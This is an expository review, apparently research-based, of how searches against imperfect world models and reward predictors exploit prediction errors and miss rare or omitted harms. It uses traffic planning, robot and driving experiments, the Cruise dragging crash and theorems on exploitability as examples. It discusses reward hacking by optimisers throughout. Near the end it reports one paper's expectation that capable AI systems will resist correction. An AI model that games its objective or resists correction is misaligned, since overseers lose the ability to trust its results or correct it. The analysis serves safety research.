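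*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains why a gradient search often produces action sequences unlike the world model's training data. World models usually learn from expert behaviour, but nothing in the search keeps the plan similar to what an expert would do. The prediction errors may be small at first, but they accumulate because the model predicts each step from its own previous prediction.

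#### How common the effect is

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. They carried out the current best plan after every round of search to see whether the search had solved a problem and then lost the solution. In one task, a simulated agent had to get through a door in a wall. The planner drew 300 action sequences per round, kept the 30 with the best predicted outcomes and drew the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. Its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted outcomes kept improving.

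A longer search often makes planning worse, but not always. In seven of the 13 combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those on none.

### When unusual actions deserve to win

Unusual actions are sometimes better than familiar ones, which is why the antibiotic researchers searched unfamiliar chemistry. If unusual actions are often excellent, a search that picks them may be working as intended.

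The traffic example assumes that unusual plans are worth 2 units less on average than familiar ones, but the result doesn't depend much on this. If both kinds of plan had a mean of 0, the plan chosen from 10,000 would still almost always be unusual. It would have a predicted value of about 12.8 and a true value of about 0.5, well below the 3.4 available from a familiar plan.

The variation in the true values of unusual plans matters more. With a standard deviation of 1, none of the unusual plans is exceptionally good. If the standard deviation were 5, as large as the prediction error, the winning unusual plan would have a predicted value of about 15.7 and a true value of about 6.9. It would be badly overrated but still twice as good as the best familiar choice. The two would be equally good at a standard deviation of about 3.7.

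A search can be right to choose an unusual action if the real differences among such actions are large enough relative to the errors. The premise is therefore a weaker argument against novelty, but it still supports the narrower claim that a strong search will choose an action outside the tested ones, and that the score alone isn't enough to tell whether this was a good idea.

### Searches that stay near their starting point

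A search can only choose from the candidates it generates. If one traffic plan in a million is unusual, a search of 10,000 plans has only about a 1% chance of including one. A search is therefore likely to end up on unusual actions only if it considers enough candidates to make up for how rarely the generator produces them.

The robot experiments support this. Liu and colleagues built a planner that takes the generator's proposals, adjusts each one over five gradient steps with a penalty for moving away from the original, and picks the best. It solved 89.1% of the maze tasks, compared with 67.6% for the standard planner. In tests on one of the world models, the success rate was 94.7% with two steps and 90.7% with twenty. In a related result, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that even in a setting where unlimited optimisation of a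 fixed objective can be catastrophic, some imperfect objective combined with the right limited amount of optimisation does better than acting without any information.

However, a search that stays close to ordinary behaviour by one measure can still find large errors. Tian and colleagues restricted every individual action to the range found in the training data. In the wall task, this reduced the share of lost solutions from 52% to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, it made no difference, because nearly all the actions were already within the range. The failed plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Arbital makes the related point that gradient search may examine few candidates explicitly but still implicitly selects from a very large space by following the predictor's errors upwards.

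### Larger models and more data

The premise would also fail if better predictors made no larger errors on unusual actions than on familiar ones. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that larger predictors come closer to this. Larger proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, had smaller values of β and reached higher true rewards before the decline. Using a larger language model to write the responses did not make the problem worse. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

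More data helps too, but slowly. In the theoretical model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons used in training and K is the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, searching further brings no additional benefit and may do harm. Raising the useful limit on K by 1 takes about 2.7 times as much data. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve fitted well. By this formula, that 500-fold increase in data raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%.

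In the traffic example, a better predictor mainly delays the problem until the search is larger. Suppose the error on unusual plans were three times that on familiar ones, the ratio the BOOM benchmark found for molecules, instead of ten times. A search of 10,000 plans would then pick an unusual one only about 3% of the time, but a search of a million would do so about 20% of the time. If the errors were equally small in both groups, a search of 10,000 would pick an unusual plan only a few times in a million. A more accurate model therefore solves this part of the problem only if it also closes the gap in error between the two groups, and its accuracy on familiar plans doesn't measure that gap.

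## Why harms in particular go unpredicted

The winner of the 10,000-plan search had a predicted value about 12 units above its true value. That gap could come from exaggerated benefits or from missed harms, since errors of the same size raise the score equally in either case. The fourth premise is that missed harms account for much of the gap.

How much of the gap comes from harms depends partly on the size of the errors. Suppose that errors in predicted benefit and in predicted harm are normal, independent and zero on average, with standard deviations B and H. On average, underrated harm then accounts for this share of the winner's optimism:

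H² / (B² + H²)

If the errors are equally large, the share is half. If harm errors are twice as large, it is four fifths.

This imbalance grows when a predictor omits effects, as a toxicity model does with a dangerous fragment that was missing from its training data. Omitting a benefit makes an action look worse than it is, so the search tends to pass it over, while omitting a harm makes an action look better. The selected actions will therefore mostly be ones with omitted harms, even if the predictor omits benefits just as often. An action can also be selected because its benefits are overrated, but only if the predictor has exaggerated or invented a benefit. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for predictors that omit more than they invent.

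Learned harm estimates tend to be too low in at least one setting. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, studied two methods for training simulated agents to earn reward while keeping harm below a limit. During training, the predicted harm was consistently lower than the actual harm, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The cause is the optimiser's curse with the sign reversed, because training that favours low predicted harm also favours errors that make harm look low. The same process overrates rewards, so this doesn't show that harms are harder to predict. But *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in predicted reward don't matter if the actions are still ranked correctly. When a system compares predicted harm with a fixed limit, an underestimate can let an unsafe action through even if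 the ranking is correct.

### Serious harms are rare

If a harm occurs with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this *rule of three*, the 95% confidence interval for the harm's rate extends up to about 3/n after n trials without a harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. A harm that has not occurred in 300 trials could still have a rate of about 1%.

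Rates well below that can matter. Suppose a new junction layout brings a benefit of 4 units a day, but also a daily chance of 1 in 1,000 of a crash that does 10,000 units of harm. Its average net effect is −6 units a day. There is a 74% chance that 300 days will pass without a crash, and the recorded average will then be +4 a day. With one crash, it will be about −29. An estimate from 300 days of records is right on average but too favourable about three times in four, and a search over many such layouts will choose from those with favourable estimates.

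For road deaths, the number of trials needed is enormous. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that test driving alone can't establish that autonomous vehicles are safe before their release. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, their analysis shows that the vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three also gives 275 million miles.

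The limit covers only actions like those already tried, so three hundred safe changes to signal timings don't limit how dangerous closing a bridge could be. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, treats the assumption that conditions stay the same as the best case, useful mainly for finding out how overoptimistic a safety claim is.

Rare harms are easier to predict where it is easy to run many trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that for some prompts, harmful responses appear only after 10,000 or more samples. A test with 300 samples would miss a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000 about 97% of the time, but developers can draw many more samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, that the highest probability of a bad response among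 the prompts tested grows predictably with the number of prompts. This let them forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

Putting the upper limit, 3/n, into the score as the predicted rate of harm can distort comparisons between actions, because the limit is the highest rate the tests have failed to rule out, not the rate to expect. An action with 60 harmless trials would get a rate of 5%, and one with 3,000 would get 0.1%, even if the first were clearly the safer kind of action. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the limit this way can backfire in later calculations, and conclude that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that in drug monitoring the rule can overstate the frequency of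 unobserved side effects.

### People avoid actions that they expect to be harmful

More trials would help with rare harms, but people often refuse to run them. When statisticians use old records to judge a new way of choosing actions, they usually need *overlap*, meaning that the old way had some chance of taking every action the new way would take. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) points out that choosing actions at random would guarantee overlap, but that this can be unethical or prohibitively expensive when some actions are undesirable. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) adds that some actions have no data simply because people overlooked them.

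Partial overlap between the old and new policies is also a problem. The standard correction multiplies each recorded outcome by the action's probability under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy took an action once in 10,000 cases and the new one always takes it, each record of that action counts 10,000 times. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that such weights make estimates unstable. The alternative is to predict outcomes with a model, which may extrapolate badly.

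Bail decisions are a well-known example. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how past bail decisions therefore remove the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict. A model can still make predictions about detained defendants by extrapolating from released ones, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that nobody can assess its accuracy on the missing cases. Records of an action's effects become scarcer as experts agree more firmly that it is dangerous.

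Most recorded cases ended well, so a predictor becomes too optimistic when it fills the gaps left by a lack of overlap with whatever usually happened in the records. Lack of overlap doesn't cause this optimism by itself, because some of the missing outcomes may be good. Some detained defendants, for example, would have caused no trouble. In neurology, according to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors ever observe, so the missing outcomes may include recoveries.

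Driving data contains few crashes, and when a dangerous situation develops, the drivers who collect the data nearly always get out of it. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested what world models learn from such records. The researchers took 100 dashcam videos of real crashes, gave each of three models a frame from half a second before the impact and the car's actual path, and had it generate the next frames. Two of the models, Vista and GEM, had learned mainly from ordinary driving. The researchers trained the third on roughly equal amounts of ordinary driving and accident videos, with extra weight on image regions containing other road users.

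| | Vista | GEM | Trained with accident videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated a collision half a second before a real one | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Generated a collision in crash-free clips from the same collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Vista and GEM left the crashes out of their predictions in several ways. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished or sped up. Often the car itself slowed down or stopped, although the researchers had specified a path that continued into the collision. In those cases the model had predicted the result of a safer action than the one specified.

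The third model learned from other clips in the collection of accident videos that supplied the test scenes, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the footage. But it rarely generated collisions in the crash-free clips, so it had not simply learned that such footage ends in a crash.

The researchers also recorded six trials in which a person drove a van towards a crossing where a pedestrian dummy might appear. At selected moments, they used Vista and the third model to choose between driving on and braking. Before the dummy started to cross, Vista led to the right choice every time and the third model 90% of the time. Once the dummy was crossing, Vista led to braking 30% of the time and the third model every time. There were only two candidate actions, so a strong search can't explain Vista's mistakes, which arose because the harm was missing from its predictions from the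 start.

*ReSim* (2025) also concludes that world models trained only on expert driving inaccurately predict safe outcomes, and it adds dangerous driving from a simulator to the data. Qu and colleagues likewise staged crashes in simulation for the driving planner, because collecting them on public roads would be unacceptable. A good simulator or a record of accidents can therefore partly fill this kind of gap.

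### Some harms have no variable in the model

More data won't help if the model has no way to represent the harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

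*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports Cruise commissioned. The taxi's software lost track of the pedestrian after the first car hit her. A side camera showed her legs throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. It also misclassified the crash as a side impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the collision software used features such as the location and severity of the impact to determine whether to pull over or stay put. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk, and might have done so after a real side impact.

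According to the published accounts of the dragging, the software lacked a model of the situation, because it did not represent a person trapped under the car. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites the dragging as an example of model exploitation, in which a system that optimises against a learned model finds and uses the model's errors. The accounts don't support that reading. The software selected one of a few standard responses, and nothing in the accounts suggests that a strong search found a high-scoring manoeuvre.

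Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, ruling out even a rate of one per 10 million miles would take 30 million miles without such a collision. But once engineers knew about the situation, they could change the software within weeks, and Cruise reported that the updated version would have kept the taxi still.

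#### When the score leaves out something people value

The score can also omit a harm that the predictor could represent, as it omits crashes in the traffic controller that scores only delays and queues. It isn't obvious why this should be dangerous, since a search that ignores crashes might accidentally cause more or fewer of them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which whatever the score omits will get worse. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but the score includes only some of them. The crucial assumption is that resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Once resources are fully used, getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another.

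Their first theorem is that if the search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources for an attribute in the score. The score would then rise, so the search would not have settled.

The minimum might be tolerable, so this theorem alone doesn't imply a loss. A second theorem assumes that, for any level of value u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that an extreme change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Optimising any incomplete score will then eventually push the true value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

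Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with amounts of 1, 1, 7 and 7, no amount can fall below 0, and the score counts only revenue and engagement. If the search raises those two equally and takes the resources equally from the others, this happens:

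| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The search helps at first, because the starting point had too little revenue and engagement, but it later does damage. This happens even though no prediction in this example is wrong, because the designers left out the attributes that are hard to measure and the search reduced those to increase the others.

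The resource assumption is strong. A better junction might reduce both delays and crashes, in which case choosing designs by a score that counts only delays would also reduce crashes. The theorems apply once the search has used up such improvements and keeps going. Even then, the loss can be modest if the omitted attributes can't fall very far, as in the table.

### Small harms to many people

Some harms are too small to detect in an individual but large in total. Suppose a traffic plan makes each of a million residents 0.01 units worse off, on a scale where residents' outcomes normally have a standard deviation of 1. The total harm is 10,000 units. A trial comparing two groups would need about 157,000 residents in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with 1,000 in each would usually fail to detect the harm, and if the engineers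 then entered it as zero, the plan's score would be 10,000 units too high.

A benefit of 0.01 per person is as hard to detect as a harm of the same size, but people usually set out to measure the benefit they are aiming for, while harms can turn up where nobody is looking. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. It also warns that general quality-of-life questionnaires can't replace a detailed evaluation of safety.

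Shared errors add up across people, as with the misjudged junction, and even a slight correlation is enough for them to dominate the total. If n people each have a prediction error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the total error is

σ × √[ n + n(n − 1)ρ ]

For a million people and σ = 0.01, the total error has a standard deviation of 10 if the individual errors are independent, and about 1,000 if the correlation between them is 0.01. A shared error with a standard deviation of only 0.001 per person, a tenth of the typical individual error, could produce that correlation. The shared error would hardly be noticeable in a single person's prediction, but it accounts for 99.99% of the variance of the total error.

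The imbalance grows with the number of people covered. With four million people, the total from independent errors doubles to 20, while the total from correlated errors quadruples to about 4,000. Correlated errors are likely when one model makes all the predictions. If these errors differ from plan to plan, the search will favour plans whose harms the model understates or whose benefits it overstates.

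### Predictors that overstate harm

Some predictors instead exaggerate harms. Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles in August 2024 because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024). Unnecessary braking can itself cause a crash, so exaggerating one harm may lead to another.

Developers can also deliberately train a predictor to overestimate harm. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) describes a harm predictor trained so that its average prediction for unsafe and unfamiliar actions is at least a chosen threshold. If this works, the predictor will tend to overestimate the harm of unfamiliar actions, and the fourth premise will be false for it.

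Data can also over-represent harms. From the accident videos, the researchers who tested Vista and GEM extracted 6,194 training clips of crashes and only 1,745 of normal driving. A model trained on these clips alone would have seen far more crashes than any driver does, but the researchers mixed in ordinary driving, which kept false collisions fairly low. Drug monitoring also records harms systematically, since doctors and patients report suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale but don't file reports when a treatment goes well. Even there, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests that analysts also try multiplying the number of observed cases by up to 10, to allow for unreported cases.

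Overestimating harm changes which plan the search ranks first only if the predictor does it more for some plans than for others. To keep the search away from an untested plan with a hidden harm, the predictor has to raise its harm estimate for that plan by more than it raises its estimates for familiar ones.

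## Whether a more accurate model removes the problem

A perfect model would never miss a harm that the score includes. Real models still make some errors, so training a more accurate one solves the problem only if the remaining errors have little effect on which actions a search selects.

### When the model ranks two policies the wrong way round

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) defines a learned model as *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

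true value of π > true value of π′

predicted value of π < predicted value of π′

An agent that trusted the model would choose π′, the worse of the two. A single pair like this is enough to make the model exploitable.

A model can have the wrong probabilities without being exploitable. In one of the paper's examples, the model mixes the true probabilities with 30% pure chance, which changes the predicted values but not the order of the policies being compared. The paper calls a model *equivalent* to reality if it ranks all the available policies correctly, and *trivial* if it gives them all the same value.

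The main theorem is that every model that is neither equivalent nor trivial is exploitable, provided that the set of available policies is large enough and reality itself isn't trivial. The set is large enough if it contains at least one policy whose action probabilities can all be changed slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. The set of all policies qualifies, and so does the set of policies whose value is within some margin of the best. For sets this large, a nontrivial model can't be imperfect only in the harmless sense of treating some good and bad policies as equal. If its ranking differs from the true one at all, it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order.

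#### Why the proof is harder than for rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had already proved a similar theorem about reward functions. They call two reward functions hackable if there is a pair of policies that one function ranks one way and the other ranks the opposite way. Their proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a sum over states and actions:

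value = Σ reward(state, action) × visits(state, action)

A policy's visit count for an action in a given state is how often it takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. If the environment stays the same, the policy's values under two reward functions are both linear functions of these visit counts. Unless both values increase in the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

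This argument fails for two world models because they predict different visit counts for the same policy. A policy's value also isn't linear in the model's probabilities, since probabilities multiply along a path. If each of two steps succeeds with probability p, both succeed with probability p².

The newer proof instead uses the fact that the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. It compares the directions in which the true and predicted values rise fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, a small change to the policy can raise one value while lowering the other, which produces an inverted pair. If they agree throughout even a small region, the two rankings must agree everywhere, because both values are ratios of this kind, and the models are equivalent.

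#### Choosing from a finite list

The city chooses from a list of 10,000 plans, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For finite lists of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that an imperfect reward function can sometimes be safe. Under mild conditions, for every reward function there is another that ranks the listed policies differently but never reverses the order of any two.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen), each worth 1. An imperfect reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never scores a worse combination above a better one. This is no longer true if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 under the imperfect reward and always cleaning the kitchen scores 0, although their true values are 0.5 and 1.

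No such general guarantee holds for world models. The counterexample in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward at every step, another never does, and the third earns a reward in only one of the states. Their order is the same whatever the model predicts about movement between the states, so an imperfect but safe ranking can't exist and the guarantee fails. This is little evidence that finite lists are dangerous. Whether a model misranks the plans on a particular list depends on its errors about those plans.

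### How far ahead a model can safely plan

Small inversions may not matter, so the paper also defines a weaker condition. A model is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies where the first is better than the second by more than ε in reality, but worse by more than ε according to the model.

Suppose that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, taking the worst case over all states and actions. Let h be the effective planning horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) if each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. A known result called the simulation lemma limits the error in any policy's predicted value to

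B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

To invert a pair by more than ε in both directions, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so B must be greater than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the *safe horizon*:

H = ½ × [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps if the largest error is 1%, and 101 steps if it is 0.01%. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore lets the planner look about nine times as far ahead.

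The following case reaches the limit exactly. A machine earns 1 per step while it runs. One button is safe, and each press of the other has a 1% chance of breaking the machine permanently. The model has the two buttons swapped. With a horizon of 11 steps, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 and always pressing the risky one is worth 11/1.1 = 10, so following the model loses 1. With a horizon of 101 steps, the same mistake loses 50.5, half of what the safe button is worth.

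The formula gives little reassurance about untested actions. Because δ is a worst case, one badly predicted action can determine it, however accurate the model is elsewhere. If some prediction might be completely wrong, δ could be 1, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 would then be two steps.

Severe harms also shorten the safe horizon, because the formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and rescaling a wider range to fit shrinks the tolerance. If rewards range from −10,000 for a crash to 0, a tolerance of 1 unit becomes ε = 0.0001. With an error of 1%, the safe horizon is then 1.01 steps.

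Actual inversions can be much smaller than the bound. With a horizon of 10 steps, the largest inversions in the paper's two examples of exploitable models are 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds are 8.8 and 8.5 respectively.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a large enough set of policies contains an inverted pair, but not that the pair matters or that a search will find it. The pair in the proof comes from taking a very small step, so the two policies may be almost equally good.

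There are also inversions that a search would rarely find. If the model badly underrates an excellent policy, this counts as exploitable, but a search for high scores is unlikely to lead to that policy. Skalse and colleagues make this point about rewards, remarking that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately imperfect rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, although the theorem suggests that nearly all such rewards are hackable.

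The theorem therefore supports the view that training won't remove every misleading error. The evidence that strong searches find such errors comes from experiments, such as those with the maze robot and the door in the wall.

### Accuracy on held-out data and on selected actions

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on *held-out data*, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A search doesn't draw its actions from that source. In the traffic example, the typical (root-mean-square) error would be about 0.7 in a test on plans drawn at random from all 10,000, and 0.5 in a test on familiar plans alone. The plan the search picks has an error of about 12.

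Average error also includes many errors that don't affect the choice. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model predicts 12 variables, six of them irrelevant to the task. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose errors were only in irrelevant variables, and 37% of the time with the model whose errors were mostly in relevant ones.

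Wang and colleagues introduced the errors deliberately and knew which variables mattered. Developers often don't know this, and the method worked poorly when the researchers had to estimate relevance from a learned model. Relevance also depends on the task. In a second task, a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two exits was the goal and which was a fatal hazard.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, tested models on actions that a search had selected. They took 128 candidates from the end of a planner's search, carried out each one in a simulator from the same starting state, and compared the model's pick with the candidate that was truly best. Further training reduced the prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but it significantly improved the picks in only seven. In a task where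 a robot arm moves a cube, one training method reduced the error by 23% and changed 80% of the picks, but 13% of the picks got better and 16% got worse.

A more accurate model doesn't always lead to better choices, partly because an error shared by all the candidate actions has little effect on which of them looks best. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into a part shared by all actions from the same start and a part specific to each action. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those, correcting only the action-specific part led to better choices than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. In a separate study of another model, correcting the shared part worked better in two tasks, so the shared part can matter too.

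World models of this kind predict compressed descriptions of images, and a term in the training objective keeps those descriptions varied. Min and colleagues also tried removing this term. Prediction error fell by a factor of about ten thousand, but planning got worse on every task. Descriptions that hardly vary are easy to predict but of little use for choosing actions.

Accuracy still helps. Across the 18 combinations that Lu and colleagues tested, larger reductions in error tended to go with larger improvements in the picks (a rank correlation of 0.61). But a more accurate model can do worse over longer plans. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of a world model on a task with two rooms joined by a door. The more accurate versions were better at reaching nearby goals. For distant goals, the least accurate version did by far the best,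 and the other two finished farther from the goal than an agent acting at random. The comparison used a single task and one training run per version.

#### Designing a test on selected actions

To test a model on selected actions, testers would run the search at the strength intended for use, carry out the actions it selects, and compare the results with the predictions. They would need to compare harms separately, because overestimates of benefit and harm can cancel out and leave the total accurate. They would also need to try several search strengths, since a result for 100 candidates is weak evidence about a search over 10,000.

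Tian and colleagues' round-by-round test on the wall task is one version of this, and they suggest starting with about 50 problems. Also executing some of the candidates the search rejected, as Lu and colleagues did, shows whether it had a better option.

These experiments were all run in simulators. In a real city, testing the plan the optimiser selects may mean closing a bridge, and 50 such tests would usually miss a serious harm that occurs with one in 100 selected plans.

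Inspecting the predictions is a poor substitute for carrying out the plans. In the wall task, Tian and colleagues tried to use the predicted outcome to tell failed plans from successful ones, but this scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predicted endings of all but one of the failed plans were also as close to the training data as real images were.

### Repairing the model

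Another response to errors is to keep the search away from places where the model may be wrong. Qu and colleagues point out that this gives up any improvement that lies beyond the model's coverage. Repair avoids that loss by finding and correcting the errors that the search uses.

The most direct way to correct the model is to let the planner act, record what happens and retrain the model on the results. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) did this for a simulated robot arm. One world model had predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. After retraining on the planner's own attempts, including its failures, success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with that model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The paper does not settle when the planner will again exploit the model's errors. A search against the repaired model may find different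 errors, so it needs to be tested again on newly selected actions.

Sometimes the problem comes from a specific fault in the data. Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the wall task to recorded positions that disagreed with the images. A model retrained on corrected positions succeeded 82% of the time, up from 39%. This is good evidence that a more accurate model can remove much of the problem when engineers know what is wrong with the original model.

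#### Asking which imagined outcome is more realistic

Retraining on failures requires letting the failures happen. RENEW, the method proposed by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, uses judgements about imagined outcomes instead. The model generates two short *rollouts* (simulated sequences of states and actions), and a rater picks the more realistic one. The rater has to judge realism rather than success, because a rater who wanted the agent to exit a maze quickly might prefer a rollout in which it passes through a wall.

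If ℓ(A) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to rollout A, the method assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Training then makes the rollouts that raters preferred more probable under the model. Most of RENEW's questions are about situations where several copies of the model make different predictions, since errors are more likely there.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on simulated mazes. They first trained each model on 500 recorded moves, then gave it 1,600 preference labels. The table shows the percentage of moves whose result the model predicted correctly.

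| Maze size | Before | After untargeted questions | After RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

A program supplied the labels instead of people. It knew the true result of each move and chose the prediction closer to that result, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method copes with human mistakes.

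A model trained from scratch on preferences also needed about a million labels to become as accurate as one trained on 1,000 observed moves. In two tasks with continuous motion, targeted questions gave worse results than untargeted ones at the setting that gave the best results overall. For a simulated two-link arm, the final error was 18.6 with targeted questions and 15.1 with untargeted ones. Disagreement between the copies was a less reliable sign of error there.

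The maze results measure accuracy over all moves, and the researchers did not run a planner to see whether it still exploited the model. At 97.2% accuracy, it still could. If the errors were scattered at random, a 30-step route would include at least one wrongly predicted move 57% of the time, compared with 98% before the repair. A planner searching for shortcuts could choose routes with such errors more often than that.

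Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim to correct only obvious violations of physics, such as objects passing through walls. Raters may miss errors that look realistic, like the ordinary-looking endings of failed plans in the wall task. When the driving models Vista and GEM left out a crash by having the car slow down, the result could also have looked natural to someone who didn't know the car's intended path.

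Tian and colleagues address this kind of error with a *round-trip check*. A small network estimates the total movement that would connect successive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. In the wall task, this raised success from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time across the tasks. The check can detect a predicted future that doesn't follow from the planned actions, even if it looks realistic, but not a harm that has no effect on the predicted states.

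### The argument for limiting optimisation

Some researchers conclude that developers should limit the search itself because no model will be accurate enough. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make this case for general-purpose AI systems. They begin with a standard breakdown of how far a trained system falls short of the best possible one:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

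Approximation error arises because a model of limited size can't represent every function. Estimation error arises because the training data are finite, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best available solution. In practice all three are greater than zero, so even a perfectly specified objective would produce an imperfect system. Developers also can't specify the objective perfectly, since human preferences are vague and depend on context.

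El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that strong optimisation can do harm when the errors have heavy enough tails. Maier and colleagues build on this result and argue that nobody can check in advance whether the harmful case applies, because that would require a mathematical description of what people want. They consider it a plausible default for general-purpose systems, whose behaviour can go wrong in many ways that the objective doesn't cover. They also expect capable systems to resist correction, which could make the damage irreversible. They therefore propose stopping optimisation early, with a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model.

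The first half of the argument is convincing, but it shows only that some error remains, and the harmful case requires errors of a particular kind. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a "benign" case in which the measure becomes less informative as optimisation continues, but the goal still rises to its maximum. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results on tails cover only specific families of distributions. Not knowing which case applies is a reason for care, but it doesn't make the harmful case the likely one.

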